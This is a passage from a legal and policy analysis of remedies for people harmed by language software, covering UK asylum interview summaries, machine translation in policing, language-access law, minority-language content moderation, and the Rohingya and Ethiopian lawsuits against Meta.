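The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. One answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' countries. The other, available to all asylum caseworkers since April 2026, summarises interview transcripts. Many applicants speak through an interpreter, so the summary is another stage where details can be lost.

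In a pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, and the quality of their decisions did not seem to change. But specialists had already checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group found no such check in everyday use.

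Specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026. They failed 22% at first assessment, and 30 of the 56 they examined at a second stage, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Open Rights Group calculates that the sample was about 0.3% of all summaries, but this assumes one summary for each of an estimated 70,000 cases. The Home Office has not disclosed the actual total.

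The 22% and the 9% aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed. Illingworth explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that a summary now fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that cannot make the summary fail. This is a serious gap, because if an applicant describes two arrests and the summary mentions only one, every sentence in it may be accurate and the caseworker will see nothing wrong.

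The government answers that the tool does not make decisions and that caseworkers must read all the evidence, as the then asylum minister told Parliament in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). Illingworth objects that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes by spending less time reading the transcript. The saving doesn't prove carelessness, because a caseworker who knows the outline of a story can read it faster without missing much. But some transcripts exceed 50 pages, and cutting the reading time by a third probably involves some skimming. In the pilot, a caseworker who suspected an error had to search the whole transcript, because the summaries gave no references to it.

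Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that software has summarised it. The summary is personal data, so an applicant who knew about it could request a copy. However, British law lets the Home Office refuse some requests that would prejudice immigration control.

The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). An inspection could expose faults in the Home Office's asylum tools, but it would not reopen anyone's case.

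### Getting a new decision

People harmed by an official's reliance on bad language software have several possible remedies, and only some of them involve money:

| Remedy | What it can provide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A fresh decision on the facts | Delay and short deadlines |
| Judicial review | An order cancelling an unlawful decision or stopping a practice | The official may lawfully reach the same decision again |
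| Exclusion of evidence | A trial without the evidence police obtained unlawfully | Mostly limited to criminal cases |
| Human-rights damages | Money for a breach of a protected right | Often small, and sometimes at the court's discretion |
| Ordinary damages | Money for a wrong such as false imprisonment or negligence | Immunity, or no duty of care |

An appeal is well suited to errors that the applicant doesn't know about, because a British tribunal judge hears the applicant's evidence and decides the asylum claim afresh. The applicant doesn't have to prove that a summary was wrong, or even know that there was one. The main drawback is the wait, which averages 63 weeks according to Right to Remain's *Changes to asylum appeals*, with more than 80,000 asylum and protection appeals outstanding.

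The government wants a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority to take over these cases (Bell, *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)*, 2026). The International Bar Association's *Immigration* reports that a higher court could still review suspected legal errors. But such courts do not normally rehear the facts, so if a summary had distorted someone's story, that person would depend heavily on the new body's independence and care.

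In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion the group commissioned, identifies several grounds for challenging the asylum tools this way. The Home Office may act unfairly by hiding the summaries from applicants, base decisions on factual errors, or fail to investigate properly how well the tools work. It may also breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights if inaccurate summaries prevent it from rigorously assessing the danger of torture. No court has ruled on these arguments. The fairness argument seems the most promising because it rests on the Home Office's failure to inform applicants, which ministers have admitted.

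A successful review can also end a practice for everyone. Foxglove, a British campaign group, says its 2020 legal challenge stopped the Home Office from using a visa algorithm that discriminated by nationality.

Benefit appeals are unusual because winning one can bring money directly. Suppose a woman in Ohio loses $300 a month in food assistance because a machine-translated letter gave her the wrong deadline. If she wins a hearing four months later, the state has to restore $1,200. But she normally has 90 days to request that hearing, and the letter telling her so may be translated by the same software, which could get that deadline wrong too.

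### Why a proven error seldom leads to damages

Courts often require proof that an error affected the outcome. In England, judges must normally refuse a remedy in judicial review if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. In the United States, someone who challenges a deportation order because of bad interpreting generally has to show that better interpreting would probably have changed the result.

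This rule is reasonable, because without it officials would have to repeat thousands of decisions over trivial slips. But it makes applicants prove what an official would have concluded from an accurate version of their words. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled for a Guatemalan speaker of Quiché, partly because many of his recorded answers made no sense as replies to the questions. Modern language models leave fewer such clues, because their wrong translations can read perfectly well.

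The same reasoning can reduce damages to almost nothing. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court found that the Home Office had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy. It awarded nominal damages of £1, because the Home Office could and would have detained them lawfully anyway.

In the United States, officials also have *qualified immunity*. They don't have to pay damages for violating someone's constitutional rights unless the law at the time clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. An innocent driver searched in the same way as Cruz-Zamora would therefore struggle to win damages from the trooper. The Kansas court had not yet ruled at the time of the search, trial court rulings rarely count as clearly established law, and the judge in Texas had accepted a similar use of Google Translate. The driver could not easily sue Kansas instead, because states are largely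 immune from federal claims for damages.

Federal officers are even harder to sue for constitutional violations because the Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of claims against them. A statute permits some negligence claims against the federal government, but it excludes claims based on decisions involving policy discretion. The government could argue that choosing software over interpreters to save money is such a decision.

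British police and ministries have no comparable general immunity, and in most years the Home Office pays millions of pounds to people it has unlawfully detained. But an arrest can be lawful even when the suspect is innocent, if the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion. If English police had arrested the Palestinian worker, he could have argued that an unchecked automatic translation was not a reasonable ground. He would have had a fairly strong case, because an Arabic speaker could have checked the two words in a minute.

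An asylum seeker who was wrongly refused but never detained has a weaker claim to compensation. In English law, an unlawful administrative decision doesn't by itself entitle anyone to damages, and courts are reluctant to find that officials owe applicants a duty of care.

Human-rights law fills part of this gap. The European Convention gives victims of unlawful detention an enforceable right to compensation. For most other breaches, British courts award money only if it is necessary to give the victim "just satisfaction", and they may decide that a favourable ruling is enough. Claimants normally have one year to sue. They also can't rely on the Convention's right to a fair trial in an asylum case, because the European Court of Human Rights held in 2000 that this right does not cover decisions about foreigners' entry and stay. The largest payments for automated mistakes by public bodies, in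 the Netherlands and Australia, followed national scandals affecting many thousands of people.

### The American retreat from language access

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act is the main source of language rights in the United States, because it applies to the many police forces, state courts and benefit offices that receive federal money. In 1974 the Supreme Court relied on it to require San Francisco's schools to help Chinese-speaking pupils who couldn't follow lessons in English. In 2000 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to make their programmes accessible to people with limited English and to issue guidance for the organisations they funded.

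A year later, in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the Supreme Court made these duties much harder to enforce. Martha Sandoval had sued Alabama for offering its driving-licence test only in English. The ruling, which limits students' Title VI lawsuits to intentional discrimination, also defeats most claims over bad translation, because a benefits office that buys poor software is usually trying to save money, not to harm Spanish speakers. Someone harmed by that software could still complain to the federal government, whose regulations covered disparate impact, but had to rely on it to act.

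Since 2025 the federal government has moved in the opposite direction. President Donald Trump declared English the official language on 1 March 2025 and revoked Clinton's order. According to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to 'Non-Essential Language Services'*, a Justice Department memo that July called for fewer multilingual services and encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations and announced that it would no longer pursue disparate impact cases against organisations it funds. The Department of Transportation and the health department have since made similar changes. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's.

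The Justice Department argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. It also argues that the old rules exposed organisations to liability for disparities they might not know about and pressed them to take race into account. This second argument is weaker when the disparity comes from language. An office that sends English letters to people who have told it they can't read English can predict that they won't understand them, and it can hire an interpreter without considering anyone's race.

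On 12 November 2026 the Justice Department issued new guidance saying that "agencies should strive to operate solely in English" (quoted in Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The public can comment until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* notes that the 2025 memo applies to federal agencies and did not change the obligations of state and local bodies that receive federal money. In an April 2025 notice, the federal government accepted that denying language help can sometimes be evidence of discrimination. Three Democratic senators introduced a bill in July 2026 to protect language access at federal agencies, according to Maui Now's *Hirono co-sponsors bill to protect federal language access services*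 (2026). For now, though, the federal government is encouraging agencies to use machine translation while giving people harmed by it fewer ways to complain.

### The European right to an interpreter

In most of the EU, a 2010 directive gives criminal suspects who don't speak the language of the proceedings a more specific right. They are entitled to interpretation during police questioning and court hearings, and to written translations of essential documents such as the charges and the judgment. Both are free, even if the suspect is convicted. Suspects must also be able to complain that the interpretation isn't good enough for a fair trial, without having to prove discrimination.

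The directive does not address whether software can replace an interpreter. It allows interpreters to work by video or telephone and requires states to take steps to ensure quality, which suggests that its drafters had people in mind. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that interpretation must be good enough for suspects to understand the accusation against them, and that national courts must be able to check this. The defence would therefore have a good argument if police questioned a murder suspect through a phone app. American federal courts must also provide interpreters, but only for court proceedings, not roadside questioning like Wolting's.

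The directive doesn't create a right to damages, and it covers only criminal proceedings. Asylum applicants have separate interpretation rights in EU law. The AI Act will classify many tools that help officials examine asylum claims as high-risk. However, one of its recitals lists translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may be exempt from the strict rules. A system that mistranslated "my father" as "my boss" on an asylum form might therefore face fewer checks than one that assessed the finished application.

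### When no interpreter is available

There is a good case for machine translation when the alternative is no translation. A police officer at a roadside at night may need to find out whether someone is injured, and a shelter may have no one who speaks a new arrival's language. Waiting for an interpreter can keep a person in a cell for hours longer. Human interpreters also make mistakes, and unless someone records the conversation, there is no text to check. Today's systems handle context much better than those of 2017 and would probably translate Wolting's question correctly.

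Faster asylum decisions would also help applicants, though the British tools haven't yet been shown to speed them up. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. Many things affect that number, so the drop doesn't show that the summaries slowed decisions.

As translation software improves, people harmed by its remaining errors could find it harder to get recourse. It is more reasonable for an officer to trust a system that is generally reliable, which makes it harder to exclude evidence or prove negligence after a mistake. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors similarly helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. Safeguards therefore need to make individual errors easy to find and challenge, as well as reduce their number.

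The most basic safeguard is a complete record of the original speech or text, exactly what the official entered, and what the software produced. With that record, the Kansas court would have known what question Cruz-Zamora answered. If an agency fails to keep one, courts could presume that the translation or transcription was wrong, much as courts presume a defect under the EU's new product liability rules when a company withholds evidence. Agencies would then have a reason to keep records even when the person affected has the burden of proof.

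A human interpreter should handle any exchange in which one word can decide a case, such as consent to a search, a confession or an account of persecution. If none is available, an official could use software for urgent questions and have an interpreter check the recording before anyone relies on the answers. This would cost money and delay some cases, but far less than using interpreters for every routine exchange would.

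People also need to know that the state used software, and to see the result in a language they understand while there is still time to correct it. For British asylum summaries, the Home Office could add references to the transcript and send both documents to the applicant or her lawyer before making a decision. Specialists would need a lot of time to check 70,000 summaries in full. An applicant can notice much faster that her summary leaves out an arrest, because she knows what she said.

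## Can a community claim for harm done to it as a group?

An asylum applicant can spot a missing arrest in a summary because the summary is about her, but many failures of language technology aren't about anyone in particular. A filter may delete slightly more of what speakers of one dialect write than of what others write. A chatbot may keep giving Roma names to the thieves in its stories across millions of conversations. Posts calling for violence against a minority may stay online because the platform's software can't read them.

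Civil law mostly compensates individuals for their own losses, and these may be too small to sue over. Suppose a marketplace's abuse filter wrongly removes one advertisement from each of 400,000 traders who write in a minority dialect, and each loses about $5 in sales. Together they have lost $2 million, but a lawyer would cost any one of them far more than $5. Stereotypes may cause no measurable individual loss. Hate speech can lead to murder, but it is hard to trace a murder to a particular post, and harder still to trace it to software that failed to catch the post.

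### How well does moderation software read smaller languages?

Moderation software makes two kinds of error, and both harm minority groups. One is removing harmless posts. In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed in an experiment how dialect affects annotators' labels. They also found that classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive than other tweets. In 2024 Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on sentences that use LGBTQ+ slurs harmlessly, as members of those groups often do among themselves. The models did worst when the text suggested that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. In those cases they scored at most 0.24 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

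The other error is leaving hate speech online. Tonneau and colleagues labelled a random sample of the tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and used it to test publicly available detectors in eight languages. The detectors' accuracy was very low, especially in non-European languages, and academic test sets had greatly overstated it. In a 2024 study of Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and others estimated that moderators would have to review about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to catch 60% of hateful tweets.

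The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook in 2022 by submitting advertisements containing hate speech and withdrawing them before they could appear. Facebook approved all eight in Burmese and all twelve in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages.

Twenty advertisements are a small sample, platforms' own detectors differ from public ones, and newer language models can process many more languages. A claimant would need current figures for the system that failed her community, but platforms publish few. The EU requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, so the reports need not cover Romani or Kurdish.

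A bad score is also not a legal wrong in itself. *No language left behind* (Birnie, 2025) finds that the two main European treaties protecting minorities and their languages predate the rise of the internet and focus on radio and television. They also bind states, not technology companies. A community therefore has no general right to software that works in its language, and has to base its claim on some other wrong, such as defamation, discrimination or negligence.

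### False statements about a whole group

American law once punished some attacks on the reputation of whole groups. In 1950 Joseph Beauharnais, who led a segregationist organisation in Chicago, distributed leaflets that urged the city to keep Black people out of white neighbourhoods and accused them of rape and robbery. A court fined him $200 under an Illinois law against publications that portrayed people of any race or religion as criminal or lacking in virtue. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that the First Amendment did not protect libel against a person or a group.

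The Supreme Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but later rulings have left it with little authority. In 1964 the Court held that libel law must comply with the First Amendment, and that criticism of a government body does not automatically defame the official in charge of it. In 1969 it ruled that states could punish people for advocating violence only if they intended to cause imminent lawless action and were likely to succeed. Illinois had dropped its group libel law in 1961. *Beauharnais* was also a criminal case, so the people the leaflets insulted received no compensation.

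In a civil claim, a person suing over a statement about a group has to show that it refers to them. A federal court in New York applied this rule in 1952 to a book that made sexual allegations about staff at the Neiman-Marcus department store. It allowed a claim by 15 of the store's 25 salesmen, because readers could take an allegation about most of such a small group to refer to each of them. It dismissed a claim by 30 of the 382 saleswomen.

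If a chatbot falsely said that all nine members of a tribal school board took bribes, each of them could probably sue. If it said the same about Native Americans in general, nobody could, even though that statement affects far more people. The usual reasons given are that readers discount sweeping claims and that political debate is full of them. The first reason is doubtful for stereotypes, which harm people by making others slightly more suspicious of every member of a group.

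European discrimination law is more open to claims without an individual victim. An Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would not want to employ gay people, although his firm wasn't recruiting. A court ordered him to pay €10,000 to an association of lawyers that defends LGBTI people's rights, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that national law may allow such claims. The ruling covers statements about employment, so it would apply more readily to a recruitment chatbot that discouraged Roma applicants than to a chatbot that wrote stories about Roma thieves.

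Outside employment, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Bulgaria in 2021 because the country's courts had given no redress to Jewish and Roma people over a politician's abusive statements about their groups. The claimants had asked for an apology and an order that the politician stop making such statements, not money.

### Concrete harm in US federal courts

Members of a group may lack standing to claim damages in an American federal court even when a statute gives them a right to money. In the *TransUnion* case over false terrorist alerts, 6,332 of the 8,185 class members (77%) lacked standing because the company had not sent their alerts to anyone. The Supreme Court compared their files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

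The ruling makes it difficult to claim damages for a bias that researchers have found inside a language model. Even if they show that the model associates a dialect with crime, each claimant will need evidence that the association affected them, perhaps through a rejected application or a false statement that reached an employer.

Belonging to a group that a system demeans is not enough either. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against Black parents who challenged the tax exemptions of racially discriminatory private schools. It held that stigma gives standing only to people who were personally denied equal treatment. The traders with deleted advertisements could meet that requirement, but other speakers of their dialect, who are merely insulted, could not. These limits apply only to federal courts, and state courts may still hear claims that federal courts must refuse, as Justice Clarence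 Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent.

### The Rohingya claims over Myanmar

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from western Myanmar. More than 730,000 of them fled the country after a military crackdown that began in August 2017, according to NDTV. In December 2021 an anonymous refugee sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in California on behalf of a proposed class, and a second anonymous woman later joined her. The first woman had fled after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. British lawyers wrote to Facebook to give notice of a parallel claim (Reuters' *Rohingya refugees sue Facebook for $150 billion over Myanmar violence* (2021)).

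The women asked for at least $150 billion, claiming strict product liability and negligence, and later added a claim that Meta had aided and abetted wrongs by others. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) sets out two kinds of allegation, one of which concerns moderation in Burmese. Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011 and came preinstalled on phones sold there. People could post in Burmese, but the tool for reporting posts was only in English, and Meta had too few moderators who could review Burmese posts.

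The rest concern ranking, the way Facebook chooses which posts to show. The women say that an algorithm introduced in 2009 promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the likes and comments then encouraged their authors to write more. To illustrate, the court compares a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry with a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws angry replies, so Facebook shows it to more people, and its author has a reason to post another.

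No court has decided whether any of this is true. In January 2024 a judge dismissed the case because the women had missed a two-year time limit. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* notes that they had sued about three years after a report commissioned by Facebook found that it had not done enough. The appeal judges seemed unconvinced by the dismissal at a hearing that December. They doubted that women fleeing genocide could have investigated Facebook's role and called a lawyer, and one called Meta's argument "silly", according to Law360's *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

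On 28 April 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230, without deciding whether the women had sued too late. The court had already ruled in earlier cases that matching users with content is part of publishing, so the women could not avoid Section 230 by calling the algorithm a defective product. The judges added that the women had not suggested in their complaint that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts.

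The women had hoped to rely on the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent immunity. The court accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but said its law did not address the liability of social media companies as publishers. The women's own expert could find no Myanmar case about a social media company. Requiring such a case is harsh on people from countries with few published rulings, which are often the countries whose languages platforms support least.

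The allegation about reporting posts in Burmese had a better chance. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protects companies from complaints that they moderated too little, but in a 2025 case against Twitter it had ruled that the immunity does not necessarily cover claims about a platform's system for reporting content. A claim about an English-only reporting tool seems close to that exception. But the Rohingya women's lawyers mentioned the tool only once in their opening brief, and the judges held that they had given up the argument. A future claimant could make it her main argument, but she would still have to prove that people would have reported the posts, that Meta would have acted, and that this would have prevented some of the violence.

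All three judges criticised the earlier rulings they had to follow. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, argued that recommending content goes beyond traditional publishing and urged the full court to reconsider. Judge Ryan Nelson agreed that the immunity had become too broad, but doubted that Facebook was a "product". The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). No decision on the request has been reported. Another Ninth Circuit panel still treated claims about recommendation algorithms as barred in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), issued on 3 November.

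A rehearing might not be enough to revive the case, because the women would have to overturn both the Section 230 ruling and the ruling on the time limit. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, points out that the time-limit ruling would stand even if Section 230 disappeared.

### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

Abrham Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. During the war in Tigray, a viral Facebook post identified his ethnicity and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that government forces were fighting. Some commenters urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

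His son sued Meta in Nairobi on 14 December 2022, together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International. Posts had falsely called Tekle an agent of the same party, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. The three want changes to Facebook's moderation and a $2.4 billion "restitution fund" for victims of hate and violence incited on Facebook (allAfrica's *Kenya*).

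Their claims rest on Kenya's constitution, including the rights to life, dignity, privacy and freedom from discrimination, as the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) records. As in the Rohingya case, some of the claims are about moderation and others about ranking:

| | Myanmar | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | No tool for reporting posts in Burmese, and too few competent moderators | Meta left dangerous posts online and treated users in Africa worse than users elsewhere |
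| Ranking | The algorithm boosted hateful posts and encouraged people to write more | The algorithm recommended incitement and hate speech to users in Kenya |
| Legal basis | Product liability and negligence | Constitutional rights |
| Sum sought | At least $150 billion | $2.4 billion fund |
| Time limit | Dismissed as too late in 2024; the appeals court did not decide the point | Not part of the 2025 dispute over jurisdiction |
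| Immunity | Section 230 bars the claims | Kenya is not bound by Section 230 |

The moderation claim is better suited to discrimination law, because unequal spending on languages is unequal treatment, and a court can compare that spending across countries. It can ask how many moderators read Amharic, how many users wrote in it, and what the same figures were for English. An algorithm that promotes angry posts everywhere is harder to call discriminatory, even if its effects are much worse in a country at war. On the other hand, the ranking claim is that Meta added to the danger, not just that it failed to remove it.

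Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against a company not registered in Kenya. It also argued, much as Microsoft did against Jeffery Battle, that the dispute arose from its terms of service and belonged in an American court. On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected both arguments. According to Gathimba, the court relied on the fact that Facebook content was being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the case began. Meta told the court that the contractor, Sama, had stopped this work in March 2023.

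Under that reasoning, employing moderators in a country exposes a company to lawsuits there, which gives it a reason to employ them somewhere else, or not at all. The petitioners also gave grounds that would be harder to avoid, including that Meta sells advertising in Kenya and that its algorithm recommends the posts to people there.

The High Court also held that the case raised questions important enough for a larger bench. It asked the chief justice to appoint an uneven number of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). The legal blog Conflict of Laws reports that Kenya's Court of Appeal had refused in 2024 to stop a lawsuit by content moderators against the company, though that was an employment case.

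The petitioners have since asked to add new evidence. The court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026, almost four years after the case began, and has not yet considered whether Facebook contributed to the professor's death.

### Who can sue on behalf of many people?

A representative action lets one person or organisation bring the claims of a large group together. This could solve the problem of the 400,000 traders, whose losses are real but tiny. Each system has its own conditions:

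| Route | Who brings the case | Main conditions | Can members get money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | A member of the class | Many members with common questions, a typical claim and adequate representation | Yes, usually unless they opt out |
| US association | An organisation with affected members | A member could sue personally, and the case fits the organisation's purpose | Rarely |
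| EU Representative Actions Directive | A body designated by a member state | For cross-border cases: non-profit, independent, and active for consumers for at least 12 months | Yes, by opting in or out depending on the country |
| Dutch collective-damages law | A foundation or association | Representative, properly governed and funded, with a close link between the case and the Netherlands | Yes |
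| GDPR Article 80 | A non-profit active in data protection | Public-interest aims, and the person's authorisation to claim compensation | Yes, where national law allows |

An American class seeking damages must also show that its common questions outweigh the individual ones. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women at Walmart sue as a class for sex discrimination, because many local managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion. Common questions should be easier to show when a single filter treats everyone's posts alike, as uniform screening software made them for the age-discrimination collective against Workday. But claims over deaths from different attacks, by different killers, would have little in common except that they all involve Facebook.

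An association can often avoid those difficulties by asking only for an order to change a practice. It usually cannot claim damages for its members, because each member would have to prove a separate loss.

The EU Directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, but not the main discrimination directives. It protects people only as consumers, so a trader acting for her business would not qualify. A villager who never used Facebook but was attacked by people who did probably wouldn't either. When the Directive applies, a designated body can seek an injunction without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless.

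The Dutch law, in force since 2020, isn't limited to consumers. It automatically includes Dutch residents who don't opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The required close link to the Netherlands can come from where most of the group live or where the harm happened. A company's Dutch base counts only if other facts also connect the case to the country. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh would therefore struggle to use the law against Meta.

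Even there, it is difficult to claim compensation for distress on behalf of a whole group. In 2024 an Amsterdam court refused at first instance to let foundations suing TikTok claim non-material damages collectively, because the harm varied too much between users.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit act for people whose data a company misuses. Countries may also let it act without anyone's authorisation, but not to claim compensation. In 2022 the Court of Justice accepted a case against Meta by a German consumer federation that did not name a single affected person. This helps people who don't know that software has misjudged them, but not a community whose language a company never built a filter for, because that community's complaint is not mainly about its personal data.

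Except for the association's case for an order, all of these routes combine individual claims, and none treats a community as having suffered a loss of its own. If a chatbot makes speakers of a language look ridiculous and their children stop using the language, class members have no obvious sum to claim.

### Is group harm too diffuse to price?

The strength of this objection depends on the harm. A marketplace could estimate the traders' $2 million from its own sales records. Courts routinely put a value on deaths and burned homes, but it is hard to decide what share to attribute to a platform when soldiers and neighbours did the killing. No court has tested how the Rohingya women's lawyers reached $150 billion. For a stereotype that nobody has acted on in any traceable way, the objection seems right, and a figure would be little more than a guess.

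A fund like the one the Ethiopian petitioners want would avoid some of these problems. The court would set a total and administrators would decide who qualifies, so victims wouldn't each need a trial. The court would still have to justify the total, and it would need rules to separate people harmed by Facebook posts from the many others harmed by the war.

### Would group claims chill speech?

Civil-liberties groups worry about the cost of lawsuits as well as the outcome. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that another ruling against Meta will force platforms into long and expensive cases over what users say. Goldman argues that publishers have always promoted some material over the rest, so liability for ranking is liability for publishing. Judge Berzon replies that a recommendation is the platform's own message and can't be attributed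 to the person who wrote the post. This is persuasive when a platform sends a notification urging someone to read a post, but less so for the order of posts in a feed, because a platform has to show something first.

The problem is worse in languages that software handles poorly. A company that fears a $2.4 billion claim but can't tell incitement from news in Amharic can easily protect itself by removing anything that looks risky. That would silence the people the lawsuit was supposed to protect. Gathimba cites experts who told Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, that Ethiopians used Facebook to share news about the war because their own media barely covered it. Mass deletion would have removed reports of massacres as well as posts calling for them.

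Courts could reduce this risk by ordering companies to improve their systems without telling them which posts to remove. A court could require a reporting tool in every language that a platform lets people post in, enough staff who read those languages, and published error rates for each language and major dialect. Error rates should count harmless posts removed as well as hate speech missed, so that a company couldn't improve its record simply by deleting more posts. During a conflict, a company might also have to stop recommending posts in languages it can't moderate, while leaving them visible to anyone who looks for them.

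Such orders have limits too. Judges are reluctant to supervise a company's staffing for years, and an American claimant would have to show a real risk of future harm to herself. An order also provides no money to a family that has already lost someone, so Abrham Meareg would still need damages. An order to fix the filter could be worth more to the traders than their $5 each. A reporting tool for Burmese speakers would be cheap to build and would not delete anything by itself, but Meta would also have to pay people to read the reports.

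## What stops a person with a good claim from bringing it?

The traders whose advertisements a filter deleted could at least see that something had happened. A rejected tenant or job applicant usually sees only a refusal and applies somewhere else. Someone who suspects the software still has to prove what it did, pay for that proof, and then collect compensation from whoever is responsible.

### Finding out that software was involved

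New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to pay for an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found published audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

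These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some had no such software and others may have notified applicants by email. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely only on the software's score, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule a person's conclusion. Two companies can therefore use the same program, and only one may have to tell applicants about it.

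Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the audit could cost much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, perhaps because employers with worse results did not publish them.

Job applicants can't sue under Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, so they depend on the city to enforce it. The city received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, which summarises a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 problems among the same companies. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, it directed only three to the right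 place. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", and the city agreed to most of their recommendations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit or notices. An applicant who received no notice seldom knows there was a tool to report, so the two complaints are poor evidence that applicants were content.

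A person may also run out of time to bring a claim. A rejected applicant in Germany generally has two months from the rejection to assert a discrimination claim against the employer. Even if she requests access to her data on the first day, the employer can take a month of that time to answer. In England, the usual time limit for a defamation claim is one year from publication, whether or not the person knows about the statement.

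### Proving what the system produced

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a woman has a fraud conviction in one answer out of 20. If the system stays the same and each attempt is independent, she has a 60% chance of not seeing the accusation in ten attempts, and she would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Decoder's journalists couldn't reproduce the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but for this reason their failure was only weak evidence against him.

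The best record is usually the company's log, but a non-user can't control how long the company keeps it. OpenAI usually deletes a ChatGPT conversation within about 30 days of the user removing it. In 2025 a US court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, but the news publishers who requested this in their copyright suit had lawyers who knew what to ask for. Courts in the United States and England expect companies to preserve relevant records once they anticipate a lawsuit, so it helps a claimant to ask in writing as early as possible. Access rights and the EU's disclosure rules for defective products are of little use once the record has been deleted.

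Developers also replace their models. By the time an expert tests a transcription system, the vendor may have released two newer versions that understand the claimant's accent better, and it can truthfully say that its current product doesn't make the error. The claimant should ask the vendor to preserve the version that made the mistake, as well as the log. If the vendor can't, an expert may have to rely on old test results and the few outputs that survive.

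A claimant should save:

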